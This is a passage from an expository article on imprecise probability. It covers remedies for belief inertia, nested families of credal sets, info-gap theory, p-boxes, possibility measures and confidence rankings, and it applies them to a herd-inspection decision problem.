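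Limiting s lets the model learn, even if t can be anywhere between 0 and 1. If s is at most 10, for example, the probability of another head after 100 heads is at least 100/110, or about 0.91. The imprecise Dirichlet model limits s and leaves t free, so the probability of heads on the first toss can still be anywhere in the interval (0, 1).

Nothing in the evidence picks out 10 as the limit. Lassiter complains that starting with a smaller set means pretending to know something, which the first premise was meant to prevent. Bradley replies that the limit can express how much risk of error a person will accept. For example, someone who wants a lower probability of at least 0.9 after 100 heads must keep s at or below about 11. Vallinder objects that proposals of this kind make the choice of set partly a matter of taste, and a Bayesian with a single prior can say the same about that prior. This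 seems right. A limit on s is a reasonable assumption, but a person who makes it can no longer criticise precise priors merely for going beyond the evidence.

Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, proposes rules of rationality that apply to the whole set rather than to each member separately. Bradley points out that learning about the coin does not require such rules, because each beta prior can be checked separately against a limit on s.

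### Dropping priors that predicted badly

The second premise can also be challenged. A prior with t = 0.2 and s = 10,000 gives 100 heads in a row a probability of about 10^−69, while the flat prior gives it about 1 in 100. Applying Bayes' rule to each prior separately keeps both in the set despite this difference.

Vallinder discusses an alternative rule that keeps a prior only if it gave the evidence more than some threshold probability. With a threshold of 0.05, the vacuous model can learn a great deal from 100 heads, after which the probability of another head is at least 0.97. But the result depends on how one divides the evidence. If one applies the rule after every toss, a prior that is certain of θ = 0.06 passes all 100 times, because it gives each head a probability of 0.06. Vallinder also warns that the rule can discard every prior. For example, if the coin lands heads 50 times and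 tails 50 times, no prior gives that exact sequence a probability above 10^−30.

Both faults disappear if the person compares each prior with the best one over the whole record of tosses. Suppose she keeps only the priors that gave the record at least 5% of the highest probability any prior gave it. After 100 heads, the probability of another head is again between 0.97 and 1. After 50 heads and 50 tails, it is between 0.38 and 0.62. Martin's method also starts from every prior but goes further, grading the values of the unknown by how well they fit the data, without using Bayes' rule.

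The difficulty is that this person's earlier and later prices are not coherent with each other. Before the tosses, she would pay nothing for a bet on toss 101 that is void unless the first 100 tosses all land heads. After 100 heads, she would pay up to 0.97 for the same bet. Bradley notes that updating every member by Bayes' rule gives the most informative bounds that are coherent with the earlier prices, so any rule that narrows the bounds further is incoherent with those prices. A statistician may reasonably drop a prior that predicted so badly, whatever prices it once supported, but doing so gives up the betting argument that justified the vacuous model, and the 5% is one more number that the evidence does not supply.

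A less drastic option is to keep every prior and give each a weight that changes with the data. Vallinder finds this promising and cites Gärdenfors and Sahlin's degrees of reliability as an example. Lyon (2017) explores a related idea, that a distribution can belong to the set to some degree. Rinard objects that this only moves the arbitrary boundary, since some distribution must still be the first to have a degree above zero.

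### A single hierarchical prior

If the weights are probabilities, the result is a hierarchical prior, a probability distribution over the candidate priors. Lassiter argues that this makes credal sets unnecessary for representing one person's beliefs. Suppose someone gives equal weight to the flat prior and to the stubborn one with t = 0.2 and s = 10,000. Her probability of heads on the first toss is 0.35, the average of 0.5 and 0.2. After 100 heads, Bayes' rule reduces the weight of the stubborn prior to about 10^−67, so it has almost no effect on her probability of another head, which is 0.99.

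Lassiter also denies that people are as ignorant as the examples suggest. Someone who has never heard of two football teams still knows that teams vary in skill and that skilled teams usually win. In Lassiter's model, each team has an unknown skill, and its performance varies slightly from match to match. The probability that the first team wins is 0.5 before any matches and is still 0.5 after each team has won 15 of 30. But the estimated difference in skill is far less spread out after the matches, and Lassiter takes this spread to be what people mean by an imprecise opinion.

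This is a good account of learning, but as with the flat density for the bent coin, the spread does not change the price of a first bet. The weights also need a justification. Lassiter concedes that precise models bring inductive policies that the evidence does not justify, but replies that no framework allows learning without assumptions. Someone who was also ignorant about the weights would have to allow all of them. Averaging priors with any set of weights produces another prior, so allowing every set gives the vacuous model again.

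Hibshman and Weninger (2021), in *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing*, try to avoid choosing weights by stacking credal sets, with confidences about confidences at each level. They conjecture, with support from simulations, that when the sets contain every distribution, the highest levels converge on a uniform distribution over the lowest. They measure uniformity by the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. For one coin toss, this is the difference between the two chances of heads, so the prior favored by this convergence would be the flat density on θ that Laplace would have chosen.

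## Nested families of probability sets

Most remedies for belief inertia need a boundary that the evidence does not supply, such as a maximum for s or a smallest starting probability. The choice of U raised the same difficulty. A person who cannot defend one boundary can let it vary and work with a whole series of credal sets, each containing the ones before it. This series is a nested family: a credal set M_h for every value of a number h, with

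M_h ⊆ M_h′ whenever h ≤ h′.

The symbol ⊆ means that every distribution in the first set also belongs to the second. The index h is called the horizon of uncertainty, a term from info-gap theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed for making decisions under severe uncertainty. In *Set-Models of Information-Gap Uncertainty*, Ben-Haim (1999) gives the example of a thin-walled cylinder, such as a missile casing, whose shape may depart from the design by up to some tolerance. Raising the tolerance adds possible shapes without removing any. At zero tolerance only the designed shape remains, a property that Ben-Haim states as a separate axiom. A nested family of credal sets need not satisfy that axiom, since a person may already be uncertain at h = 0.

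### Larger sets and wider intervals

Raising h can widen the interval for a gamble but cannot narrow it. If h ≤ h′, every expectation that f has under some member of M_h also occurs in M_h′, which has all the same members and perhaps more. Adding numbers to a collection cannot raise its minimum or lower its maximum, so

E̲_h′(f) ≤ E̲_h(f) ≤ Ē_h(f) ≤ Ē_h′(f).

As h rises, the imprecision of f therefore either rises or stays the same. Jack's urn held either 5 green, 4 red and 1 black ball, or 2 green, 3 red and 5 black. Suppose he now admits a third possibility, 3 green, 3 red and 4 black. His prize then has an expectation of 4,500 euros, which is inside the old interval from 3,500 to 7,000, so its imprecision stays the same. The probability of every event also stays inside its old interval. But a bet that pays 1,000 euros for green and loses 3,000 euros for red has an expectation of −700 euros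 under both of the original compositions and −600 under the new one, so its imprecision rises from 0 to 100 euros.

Conversely, if M and M′ are convex and closed (meaning that each includes its own boundary), and the interval from M′ contains the interval from M for every gamble, then M ⊆ M′. To see why, suppose that M had a member P outside M′. With three outcomes, each distribution is a point in a triangle, and the distributions that give a gamble some fixed expectation lie on a straight line. Because M′ is closed and convex, some straight line separates it from P. That line corresponds to a gamble f whose expectation is lower under P than under any member of M′. The interval for f from M then extends below the one from M′, which contradicts the assumption.

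For Jack, the two original compositions and their mixtures form a line segment in the triangle, and the third composition lies to one side of it. The bet on green against red separates the third composition from the segment. With more outcomes, the separating line becomes a plane or hyperplane. *A decision-theoretic approach to dealing with uncertainty in quantum mechanics* (2025) uses the same separation theorem, due to Hermann Minkowski, to show that closed convex credal sets and coherent lower expectations correspond one to one.

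All of these conditions are necessary. A non-convex set has the same bounds as its convex hull, even though the hull is larger. Likewise, a bent coin whose chance of heads could be anything strictly between 0 and 1 has the same bounds as one whose chance could also be exactly 0 or 1. Checking only events is not enough either, because Jack's third composition changed no event's interval. Miranda also notes that two different credal sets can share all their lower probabilities. The wider interval must also contain the narrower one. Giving heads a probability of exactly 0.9 is less imprecise than giving it [0.3, 0.6], but the two credal sets have no member in common.

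The sets remain nested after updating by Bayes' rule, because each updated member of M_h also belongs to the updated M_h′. A larger h therefore still gives intervals at least as wide after any evidence, even when dilation has widened all of them.

### From sets of values to sets of probabilities

Info-gap theory traditionally begins with nested sets U_h of values instead of sets of probabilities. Troffaes and Gosling take U_h = [0, h] for the infection probability r in their herd-inspection problem. A density that is zero outside [0, h] is also zero outside any longer interval [0, h′], so the vacuous models on these sets form a nested family.

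Troffaes and Gosling then argue that vacuous models are not required. An info-gap analysis looks for the decision whose worst expected loss stays acceptable up to the largest possible h. They observe that the crucial property for this analysis is that the worst expected loss never falls as h rises. Every nested family has this property, because the worst expected loss is an upper expectation. They therefore let M_h be any set of densities, provided the sets are nested, and give the imprecise Dirichlet model with h = 1/s as an example.

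One simple family that is not vacuous consists of the sets M_h, where M_h contains the beta priors with strength s = 800 and a mean of at most h. By Troffaes and Gosling's figures, the upper probability that a test of ten animals misses an infected herd is about 0.04 at h = 0.0002, 0.15 at h = 0.0008 and 0.47 at h = 0.0032.

Nesting is a stronger condition than any single decision requires. Suppose M_h contains only the distribution that puts all its probability on r = h. These sets are disjoint, and every gamble has zero imprecision at every h. Yet the expected value of any loss that grows with r still rises with h, as the method requires. For a loss that falls as r rises, such as money wasted on testing healthy animals, the expected value falls as h rises. If the worst expected value must never fall for any loss, then closed convex sets have to be nested, by the converse above. Troffaes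 and Gosling's condition is therefore the right one for a model of uncertainty meant for many different decisions.

### Sudden and gradual growth

With U_h = [0, h], the bounds on some gambles change smoothly while those on others jump. The lower bounds for the gambles below are all zero, so the upper bounds show the whole effect of raising h:

| h | Expected number infected in a herd of 250 | Probability of at least one infected animal | Probability that r exceeds 0.001 |
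|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.125 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.0010 | 0.250 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 0.0011 | 0.275 | 0.24 | 1 |
| 0.0020 | 0.500 | 0.39 | 1 |

The upper probability that r exceeds 0.001 is 0 when h is at most 0.001 and 1 when h is any larger. For these larger values of h, the interval is [0, 1] and cannot widen further. Under a vacuous model, the interval for any event about r can change only by such jumps. An official whose main concern is whether r exceeds 0.001 learns from the family only whether h exceeds 0.001.

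A linear-vacuous mixture grows more gradually. It starts from a single distribution P₀ and mixes it with every other distribution:

M_ε = { (1 − ε)P₀ + εQ : Q any distribution }.

The fixed distribution gets weight 1 − ε and the vacuous part gets weight ε, so

E̲(f) = (1 − ε) E_P₀(f) + ε inf f

Ē(f) = (1 − ε) E_P₀(f) + ε sup f.

Destercke and Dubois (2014), in *Special Cases*, interpret ε as the probability that the source of P₀ is unreliable. Their example is a watch with a known probability of being broken. If that probability is 0.2 and the watch shows three o'clock, the lower probability that it is three o'clock is 0.8. The upper probability is 1, because a broken watch may still show the right time.

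These sets are nested with ε as the index. If ε < ε′, a member (1 − ε)P₀ + εQ of the smaller set equals (1 − ε′)P₀ + ε′Q′, where

Q′ = [(ε′ − ε)P₀ + εQ] / ε′.

The two weights in Q′ are nonnegative and add up to 1, so Q′ is a distribution and the member also belongs to the larger set.

Suppose that a bag contains marbles of three colours, and P₀ gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

| ε | First colour | Second colour | Third colour |
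|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | [0.4, 0.6] | [0.24, 0.44] | [0.16, 0.36] |
| 0.5 | [0.25, 0.75] | [0.15, 0.65] | [0.1, 0.6] |
| 1 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |

Each interval has width ε. More generally, subtracting the two formulas gives an imprecision of ε(sup f − inf f), which is ε times the difference between the best and worst payoffs. For a bet that pays 10 euros for the first colour, 5 for the second and nothing for the third, the expected value is 6.50 euros at ε = 0 and between 5.20 and 7.20 at ε = 0.2. As ε increases, the family runs from a precise distribution to the vacuous model, and the interval for every uncertain event widens at the same constant rate.

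Destercke and Dubois also mix the vacuous model with a credal set instead of a single probability. This multiplies the credal set's lower expectation of f by 1 − ε and adds ε inf f. If the probability of the first colour lies in [0.4, 0.6], mixing in another 20% of the vacuous model widens the interval to [0.32, 0.68]. In *Distortions of imprecise probabilities*, Nieto-Barba, Montes and Miranda study such transformations, which make a credal set more imprecise, and ask which properties they should have.

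Another type of nested family is defined by a distance between distributions. If M_h contains every distribution within distance h of P₀, raising h never removes any of them. Ben-Haim uses such a family in a version of the game-show problem with a prize in one of three boxes. The contestant has initial probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the boxes, and learns that they may be wrong. The correct values of the first two lie in a circle around (p₁, p₂), but the host does not reveal its radius.

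The choice of distance affects the result. With initial probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, Ben-Haim's circle of radius 0.1 gives the first box the interval [0.4, 0.6] and the second [0.2, 0.4]. The third gets a wider interval, about [0.06, 0.34], because its probability is one minus the sum of the other two, whose errors can add up. Nothing about the third box itself justifies the extra width. The total variation distance, which is the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for any event, treats the boxes alike, and a distance of 0.1 gives the third box [0.1, 0.3]. Beyond a radius of about 0.14, the circle also includes points where the third box has a negative probability. One has to discard these points, which keeps the sets nested but violates another of Ben-Haim's axioms, that the sets expand in proportion to the index.

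### Nested probability boxes

For a numerical quantity X, engineers often bound the cumulative distribution function F(x), the probability that X is at most x. A probability box, or p-box, consists of a lower bound F̲ and an upper bound F̄, and its credal set contains every distribution whose F lies between them at every x. Destercke and Dubois say p-boxes are popular in safety studies because F directly shows how likely a quantity is to exceed a threshold.

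Each box contains the previous ones if, as h rises, F̲ never increases and F̄ never decreases at any x. Ferson and Tucker (2008), in *Probability boxes as info-gap models*, propose using such nested boxes in an info-gap analysis when the uncertain object is a probability distribution. The boxes can express doubt about its shape, its parameters or how several variables depend on each other. The vacuous model on [0, h] is a special case, in which F̄ jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0 and F̲ jumps from 0 to 1 at x = h.

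Suppose X has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean somewhere between −h and h. The probability that X is at most 0 is 0.5 at h = 0. It lies between 0.31 and 0.69 at h = 0.5, between 0.16 and 0.84 at h = 1, and between 0.02 and 0.98 at h = 2. These figures are also the bounds of the corresponding p-box at x = 0.

Ajenjo, Ardillon and colleagues (2021), in *An Info-gap Framework for Comparing Epistemic Uncertainty Models*, distinguish a parametric p-box, which admits only distributions of a known type such as the normal, from a free p-box, which admits any distribution between the bounds. For example, at h = 1 the free box includes a distribution that follows F̲ below zero, jumps to F̄ at zero and follows F̄ afterwards. Under this distribution, X is exactly zero with probability 0.68, while under every normal distribution that probability is zero. Both families are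 nested, and at each h the parametric set lies inside the free one. The smaller sets are right for someone who is sure that X is normally distributed, but if the normal was chosen only for convenience, they give intervals that are too narrow for all questions except those about thresholds.

### Greater spread without greater imprecision

A distribution can become more spread out without any credal set becoming larger. If X has a normal distribution centred on zero and its standard deviation rises from 1 to 10 and then to 100, the probability that X is between −1 and 1 falls from 0.68 to 0.08 and then to 0.008. The probability that X is positive remains 1/2, since each density is symmetrical about zero. Each stage has only one distribution, so the imprecision of every gamble is zero. The three one-member sets are not nested, since none contains another.

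This sequence can describe a person who expects X to vary more and more, but not one who becomes less sure which distribution is right. At every stage the person would bet on the sign of X as if it were decided by a fair coin, and someone who knew nothing about the sign would have no reason to do that.

Collecting the densities into sets does produce a nested family. Let M_h contain all the normal densities centred on zero with a standard deviation between 1 and 1 + h. At h = 9, the probability that X is between −1 and 1 lies anywhere from 0.08 to 0.68, and this range widens as h grows. The probability of a positive value is exactly 1/2 for every h, because every density in the set is centred on zero. To represent growing doubt about the sign, the centre must also vary, as it does in the p-box example. A nested family therefore represents increasing uncertainty only about the features that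 differ between its members, and its designer has to choose those features.

### Credal sets that inclusion cannot order

Two credal sets may overlap without either containing the other. The pari-mutuel model, which comes from horse-race betting, provides an example. A bookmaker who thinks that P₀(A) is a fair price for a bet on A charges 1 + δ times as much to make a profit, but never more than the 1 that the bet can return. This gives an upper probability of

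P̄(A) = min{ (1 + δ)P₀(A), 1 }.

The lower probability of an event A is the larger of (1 + δ)P₀(A) − δ and 0. The credal set contains every distribution that respects these lower bounds, so a larger δ gives a larger set. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) orders sets of this form by an index β, with 1/(1 − β) in place of 1 + δ. This relabels the sets, so that δ = 0.2 becomes β = 1/6, but keeps their order.

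For the bag of marbles with ε and δ both equal to 0.2, the two models agree on the first colour but not on the others:

| | First colour | Second colour | Third colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-vacuous mixture | [0.4, 0.6] | [0.24, 0.44] | [0.16, 0.36] |
| Pari-mutuel model | [0.4, 0.6] | [0.16, 0.36] | [0.04, 0.24] |

The distribution (0.4, 0.24, 0.36) belongs only to the linear-vacuous mixture, and (0.6, 0.36, 0.04) belongs only to the pari-mutuel set. Destercke and Dubois note that these two models typically overlap only partially when their parameters are equal. The models differ most on rare events. If P₀ gives an event a probability of 0.001, its upper probability is 0.0012 in the pari-mutuel model and about 0.2 in the linear-vacuous mixture. The same index value can therefore represent different amounts of uncertainty in two families.

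In *Nearly-Linear Uncertainty Measures*, Corsato, Pelessoni and Vicig (2019) object that the pari-mutuel price of a very unlikely event may not cover a bookmaker's fixed costs. They study a broader class in which the upper probability of any possible event is bP₀(A) + a, capped at 1. The pari-mutuel model has a = 0 and b = 1 + δ, while the linear-vacuous mixture has a = ε and b = 1 − ε. Raising a or b while holding the other fixed gives a set that contains the original. Raising one and lowering the other can give two sets where neither contains the other, as in the table.

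Unordered sets also arise when two people know different things. Suppose one person knows that the first colour has probability 0.5 but not how the rest divides, while another knows only that the second colour has probability 0.3. The first person's interval for the second colour is [0, 0.5], and the second person's interval for the first colour is [0, 0.7]. Each credal set fixes a probability that the other leaves open, so neither contains the other and no nested family can include both. Ranking them by a single number, such as their average imprecision over a list of gambles, gives an order that depends on the list. If the list contains only a bet on the first colour, the second person is more uncertain, and replacing it with a bet on the second colour reverses the order.

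## What the index of a nested family can mean

The credal sets of a nested family are ordered by inclusion, but this order does not determine whether the index h is a probability, a level of confidence or merely a label. The interpretation affects the results. In the herd problem, two ways of using the same intervals for the infection probability r give upper bounds of 0.5 and about 13 on the expected number of infected animals.

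### A bare order

In info-gap theory, h has no probability attached. When U_h = [0, h], h is a possible value of r, but an official who writes h = 0.002 claims only that [0, 0.002] allows a wider range of values for r than [0, 0.001] does. She does not claim any particular chance that r lies below 0.002.

Replacing h by h² relabels the sets without changing them or their order, so a sound conclusion must hold under both labellings. Suppose one option stays acceptable up to h = 4 and another up to h = 2. On the new scale, these limits become 16 and 4. The first option is still more robust, but by a factor of four instead of two, so neither factor is meaningful.

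A bare order requires very few judgements, but it doesn't help determine how large an h to take seriously. An official deciding whether to plan for values of r above 0.002 needs a further opinion about how large r is likely to be.

### The chance that a source is unreliable

In a linear-vacuous mixture, the index ε can be the probability that the source of the central distribution P₀ is unreliable, as with the watch that may be broken. An unreliable source may still be right, so ε is not quite the probability that P₀ is wrong.

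If ε is a probability, it should respond to evidence. Take the bag of marbles in which P₀ gives the three colours probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with ε = 0.2, and suppose that a marble turns out not to be the first colour. A reliable source gave this event B a probability of 0.5. An unreliable one leaves its probability q anywhere between 0 and 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the source is unreliable becomes

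0.2q / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2q),

which runs from 0 when q = 0 to 1/3 when q = 1. The updated credal set is again a linear-vacuous mixture, centred on the updated P₀, with weight

ε / [ε + (1 − ε)P₀(B)].

This is sensible when the source predicted badly. If P₀ had given B a probability of only 0.01, the weight would rise to 0.96. But the weight can never fall, because the denominator is at most 1, so the model also has belief inertia about the source. Even if the source had correctly predicted a hundred events with certainty, the weight would stay at 0.2, because the vacuous part contains a distribution that predicted them all too.

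The interpretation also makes most of the family redundant. A person who knows that a source fails 20% of the time holds only the credal set M₀.₂, and the other sets describe better or worse sources. The interpretation does not apply to the vacuous models on [0, h], which have no central distribution.

### Confidence levels and possibility measures

An expert may instead attach a level of confidence to each of several nested regions. In *Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, II. General framework*, Martin (2023) doubts there is any real problem where an expert could not say at least "I'm 100x% certain" that the unknown lies in some set. Suppose an expert on the exotic disease is at least 50% confident that r is in [0, 0.0005], at least 95% confident that it is in [0, 0.002], and certain that it is in [0, 1].

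The credal set contains every distribution that respects these three levels. The probability that r exceeds 0.0005 is at most 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and a distribution with half its probability at 0 and half at 0.001 reaches this bound. The probability that r exceeds 0.002 is at most 0.05, which a distribution with 95% of its probability at 0 and 5% at 0.01 reaches. Both lower probabilities are 0, since the distribution with all its probability at r = 0 respects all three levels.

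The same reasoning covers every other event. Define

π(r) = 1 for r up to 0.0005,
π(r) = 0.5 for r above 0.0005 and up to 0.002,
π(r) = 0.05 for r above 0.002 and up to 1.

The upper probability of an event is the largest value that π takes on it, because the event is most probable when its most plausible point has as much probability as the expert allows. An upper probability of this form is a possibility measure, and π is its contour. A contour need only take values between 0 and 1 and have a supremum of 1.

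| Event | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| r is at most 0.0002 | 0 | 1 |
| r is at most 0.0005 | 0.5 | 1 |
| r is at most 0.002 | 0.95 | 1 |
| r is between 0.0010 and 0.0011 | 0 | 0.5 |
| r exceeds 0.0005 | 0 | 0.5 |
| r exceeds 0.002 | 0 | 0.05 |

*Possibilistic inferential models* (Martin, 2025) gives the general rule that a distribution belongs to the credal set of a possibility measure exactly when, for every α between 0 and 1, it gives probability at least 1 − α to the region where π exceeds α. The nested regions together therefore define a single credal set.

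That set differs from every vacuous model in the family. Each of its members is a mixture that gives weight 0.5 to a distribution on [0, 0.0005], 0.45 to one on [0, 0.002] and 0.05 to one on [0, 1]. The upper expectation of the number of infected animals in a herd of 250 is therefore

250 × (0.5 × 0.0005 + 0.45 × 0.002 + 0.05 × 1) ≈ 12.8.

The vacuous model on [0, 0.002] gives 0.5. Almost all of the difference comes from the 5% probability that the expert allowed to fall anywhere up to r = 1. An official who chooses h = 0.002 "because the expert is 95% sure" and ignores any larger r leaves out that 5%.

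Possibility measures cannot express every opinion. Since π has a supremum of 1, either an event or its complement has an upper probability of 1, so every event's probability interval has 0 or 1 as an endpoint. A possibility measure therefore cannot represent the judgement that a coin's probability of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. Even for a coin known to be fair, the narrowest interval it can give for heads is [0.5, 1] or [0, 0.5]. Confidence levels on nested regions suit an unknown quantity with a most plausible value and less plausible values around it, but they describe known chances poorly.

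### Plausibility regions from data

Levels for nested regions can also come from data. Martin starts from a vacuous prior. Bayes' rule would then return a vacuous posterior, so Martin replaces it with an inferential model, a rule that turns data into lower and upper probabilities for any hypothesis about an unknown θ.

The rule first ranks the values of θ by relative likelihood. If p_θ(z) is the probability of the observed data z when θ is true, then

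R(z, θ) = p_θ(z) / sup p_ϑ(z),

where the supremum is over all possible values ϑ. The rule then converts this ranking into a contour:

π_z(θ) = P_θ{ R(Z, θ) ≤ R(z, θ) }.

Here Z stands for the data that might have arisen. The plausibility of θ is thus the chance, if θ were true, of getting data that fit θ no better than the actual data do, which makes it a p-value. The value of θ that fits best has plausibility 1, so π_z is the contour of a possibility measure.

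With 100 heads in 100 tosses, θ = 0.95 has a relative likelihood of 0.95^100, or 0.0059. If θ were 0.95, the chance of a record that fits it no better than this one, meaning 100 heads or at least 14 tails, would be about 0.006. Smaller values of θ are even less plausible, so the hypothesis that θ is at most 0.95 has an upper probability of about 0.006. The values of θ with plausibility of at least 0.05 run from about 0.97 to 1, and the lower probability of another head is about 0.99.

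These levels come with a guarantee that, whatever the true θ is, the chance that the data give it a plausibility of α or less is at most α. The region at level 0.05 therefore contains the truth at least 95% of the time over repeated use. This 95% describes the method's performance, whereas the expert's 95% was a degree of belief about r. Martin connects the two by forming the credal set of all distributions that give each region at least its level, which is a proposal rather than a consequence of probability theory. The prices it yields after any particular data avoid a sure loss. But like the rule that drops priors which predicted badly, the method goes beyond what Bayes' rule can derive from the vacuous prior.

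Martin defends accepting an imprecise answer with a theorem that Michael Balch and colleagues published in 2019. If a method always returns a posterior density, it will often give some false hypotheses a high probability. Martin illustrates this with a straight line that crosses zero at −3. Across 1,000 simulated data sets of 25 points each, a standard Bayesian analysis very often gave high probability to the false hypothesis that the line crosses zero above −1. An inferential model has at most a 5% chance of giving any particular false hypothesis a lower probability above 0.95.

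### Ranking whole credal sets

The confidence levels so far have applied to regions of possible values, but they can instead apply to the credal sets themselves. *Confidence and decision* (Hill, 2013) defines a confidence ranking as a nested family of closed convex credal sets, each corresponding to a level of confidence. A person holds a probability judgement at a given level if every distribution in the set at that level agrees with it. Larger sets support fewer judgements, but the person is more confident of those that remain.

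In Hill's example, an engineer estimates the probability that a reactor part will fail under extreme conditions. The 95% confidence interval is [0.0002, 0.0005] and the 99% interval is [0.00005, 0.00065]. The engineer is more confident that the probability is below 0.00065 than that it is above 0.0002, because the first judgement holds throughout both intervals and the second fails in part of the wider one.

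A single credal set cannot represent such comparisons. Hill (2018) points out in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* that it makes confidence all or nothing, because its members either agree on a judgement or do not. Hill extends the picture of a credal set as a committee to nested groups, with the leading scientists at the centre, all full professors in a wider circle, and all active researchers in a wider one still. A judgement on which only the leading scientists are unanimous carries less confidence than one on which all active researchers agree.

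The idea goes back to *Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making* (Gärdenfors and Sahlin, 1982), which gives each distribution a degree of reliability. The distributions that meet a reliability threshold form a set, and these sets are nested, growing as the threshold falls. Hill ranks the distributions without assigning them numbers.

Confidence in this sense is separate from probability. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (Hill, 2025) quotes the 2021 assessment of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change on how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Warming is "likely" (at least 66%) to be between 2.5°C and 4°C and "virtually certain" (at least 99%) to be above 1.5°C, both with high confidence. It is "very likely" (at least 90%) to be below 5°C, but only with medium confidence. Someone who relies on the high-confidence statements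 alone must allow a probability of up to 0.34 for warming above 5°C, since up to 34% of the probability may lie outside the likely range. Accepting the medium-confidence statement as well gives a smaller credal set and lowers the bound to 0.10. The confidence levels determine which statements are used to define each set, and they are not probabilities by which one could multiply the 0.10.

The person still has to choose a set, and Hill proposes basing the choice on the stakes, so that the more a decision matters, the more confidence the person needs in a judgement before using it. Suppose an urn holds a million balls, all red or blue. A governor knows that at most 10,000 are red, and advisers estimate that at most ten are. One bet wins $10 million on blue and loses $1 billion on red. A second wins $10,000 on blue and loses $1 million on red. If the governor relies only on what is certain,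 the lowest expected values are −$100,000 for the large bet and −$100 for the small one. If the governor is confident enough in the advisers' estimate to use it for the small bet but not for the large one, the small bet's lowest expected value becomes $9,989.90. The governor can then accept the small bet and refuse the large one without changing any belief.

Lower expectations from a fixed credal set could not support both choices, because dividing every payoff by a thousand also divides the lower expectation by a thousand. But Hill's proposal depends on what counts as one decision. A thousand small bets on the same draw add up to the large bet, so a governor who judges them one at a time may accept them all even though she would refuse the large bet.

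The ranking can also come from data. Cattaneo (2009), in *The likelihood approach to statistics as a theory of imprecise probability*, grades each distribution by the probability it gave to the observed data. Suppose 38 of 50 trials succeed, and we want the probability of at least three successes in the next five. The best-fitting success rate, 0.76, gives a probability of 0.91. Success rates with at least half the highest likelihood give probabilities from 0.82 to 0.96, and those with at least 15% of it give probabilities from 0.73 to 0.98.

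Before any data are observed, all the grades are equal. Cattaneo takes this to be complete ignorance, since there is no information for judging one model against another. He contrasts it with the vacuous prior, which resembles a group of experts who are "absolutely certain of different things" and who each keep full credibility unless an event they gave probability zero occurs. With graded models, data can reduce the ignorance because bad predictions lower a model's grade.

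The grades also limit the damage from dilation. Suppose a gamble pays 1 on outcome a, −1 on b and 0 on c, and its expectation is between −0.001 and 0.001. Learning that c did not happen widens the interval to [−1, 1]. But the updated expectation can be 1 only under a distribution that gave b probability zero and a probability at most 0.001. The observed event then had probability at most 0.001 under that distribution, so the distribution's grade falls to at most a thousandth of the highest grade.

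Grades of this kind are not second-order probabilities, because they are not additive. Suppose one model has ten times the grade of each of 20 rivals, so that it is the best supported by grade. If probabilities were proportional to grades, it would have a probability of only 1/3, and the rivals together would have 2/3. Cattaneo objects that in the Bayesian treatment "many bad probabilistic models make a good one".

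### The return of precision at the second level

Someone who refuses to give r a single distribution because the evidence does not justify exact numbers must still choose an exact index, such as an ε of 0.2, a level of 95% or a grade of 0.15. The evidence seldom justifies those numbers either, and the choice affects the results. For example, if the expert lowers the level for [0, 0.002] from 95% to 94%, the upper expected number of infected animals rises from 12.8 to 15.3.

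Lyon (2015), in *Vague Credence*, accepts the point about his own graded sets. He describes his opinion about rain by grading each probability with a beta density with parameters 21 and 6, and admits that he could not tell from his evidence whether the 6 should be 6.1. His defence is that every such model is an imperfect summary, and that a graded one at least avoids a sharp line between, say, 0.69 and 0.70. David Christensen had likened the ends of an interval to the ends of Lake Champlain, which are slightly vague but easy enough to put on a map. Patrick Maher replied that the probability of intelligent life in the Andromeda galaxy has no ends that are so easy to locate. Lyon's defence works when small changes in the grades make little difference. This can be checked, and in the herd example they make a large difference.

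Hill responds by doing without the numbers. A confidence ranking needs only an order on the distributions, which is less demanding than a probability for each one. Zanetti (2023), in *Confidence in probabilistic risk assessment*, recommends the same approach to risk analysts, who usually represent doubts about a model by a precise probability that the model is correct. Hill's reply is sound but incomplete, because an order that compares every pair of distributions is still exact. To act on that order, a person must also match each level of stakes to a particular set. Hill treats this matching as an attitude to risk-taking, like a taste, rather than a belief. The evidence then need not justify it, but two people with the same beliefs may use different sets for the same stakes.

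Adding more levels does not help. If Hibshman and Weninger's conjecture is right, a tall enough stack of credal sets ends in a single uniform distribution, which is the precision predicted in the objection. Lassiter would avoid the extra levels by starting with a precise distribution at the second level.

However, exact second-order numbers do not always imply exact prices for gambles. A second-order probability does, because averaging over it gives each gamble a single expected value. But even if the expert's levels of 50% and 95% are exactly right, the probability that r exceeds 0.0005 can be anything from 0 to 0.5, and the expert may decline both sides of a bet on it. The objection therefore works against anyone who rejects precise priors merely because their numbers are arbitrary, but not against the claim that a person with little evidence should be able to set a buying price below her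 selling price.

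## Making decisions with a nested family

An official who cannot justify a single distribution for the infection probability r must still decide how many animals to test. A nested family gives each option a range of expected losses at every h, so she needs a rule for comparing ranges. Troffaes and Gosling compare the rule from info-gap theory with two rules from imprecise probability, using the example of the herd of 250 animals at the border.

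### The inspection problem

Officials test m of the 250 animals. If any result is positive, they cull the whole herd. Otherwise the herd enters the country. The costs, in units of utility, are:

- 1000(m − 1)² for testing m animals
- 100,000 for culling the herd, whether or not it is infected
- 10 million for letting in a herd with at least one infected animal

The first and last figures come from *Robust detection protocols for uncertain introductions of invasive species* (Moffitt, Stranlund and Osteen, 2008), a study of how ports should inspect shipping containers. Troffaes and Gosling add the cost of culling and allow for mistaken test results. In their example, an infected animal tests positive with probability 0.9999 and a healthy one tests negative with probability 0.999. They admit that few real tests are this accurate.

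Infections are independent in this model, which Troffaes and Gosling regard as the worst case. If one sick animal immediately infected all the rest, a single test would be enough to find the disease.

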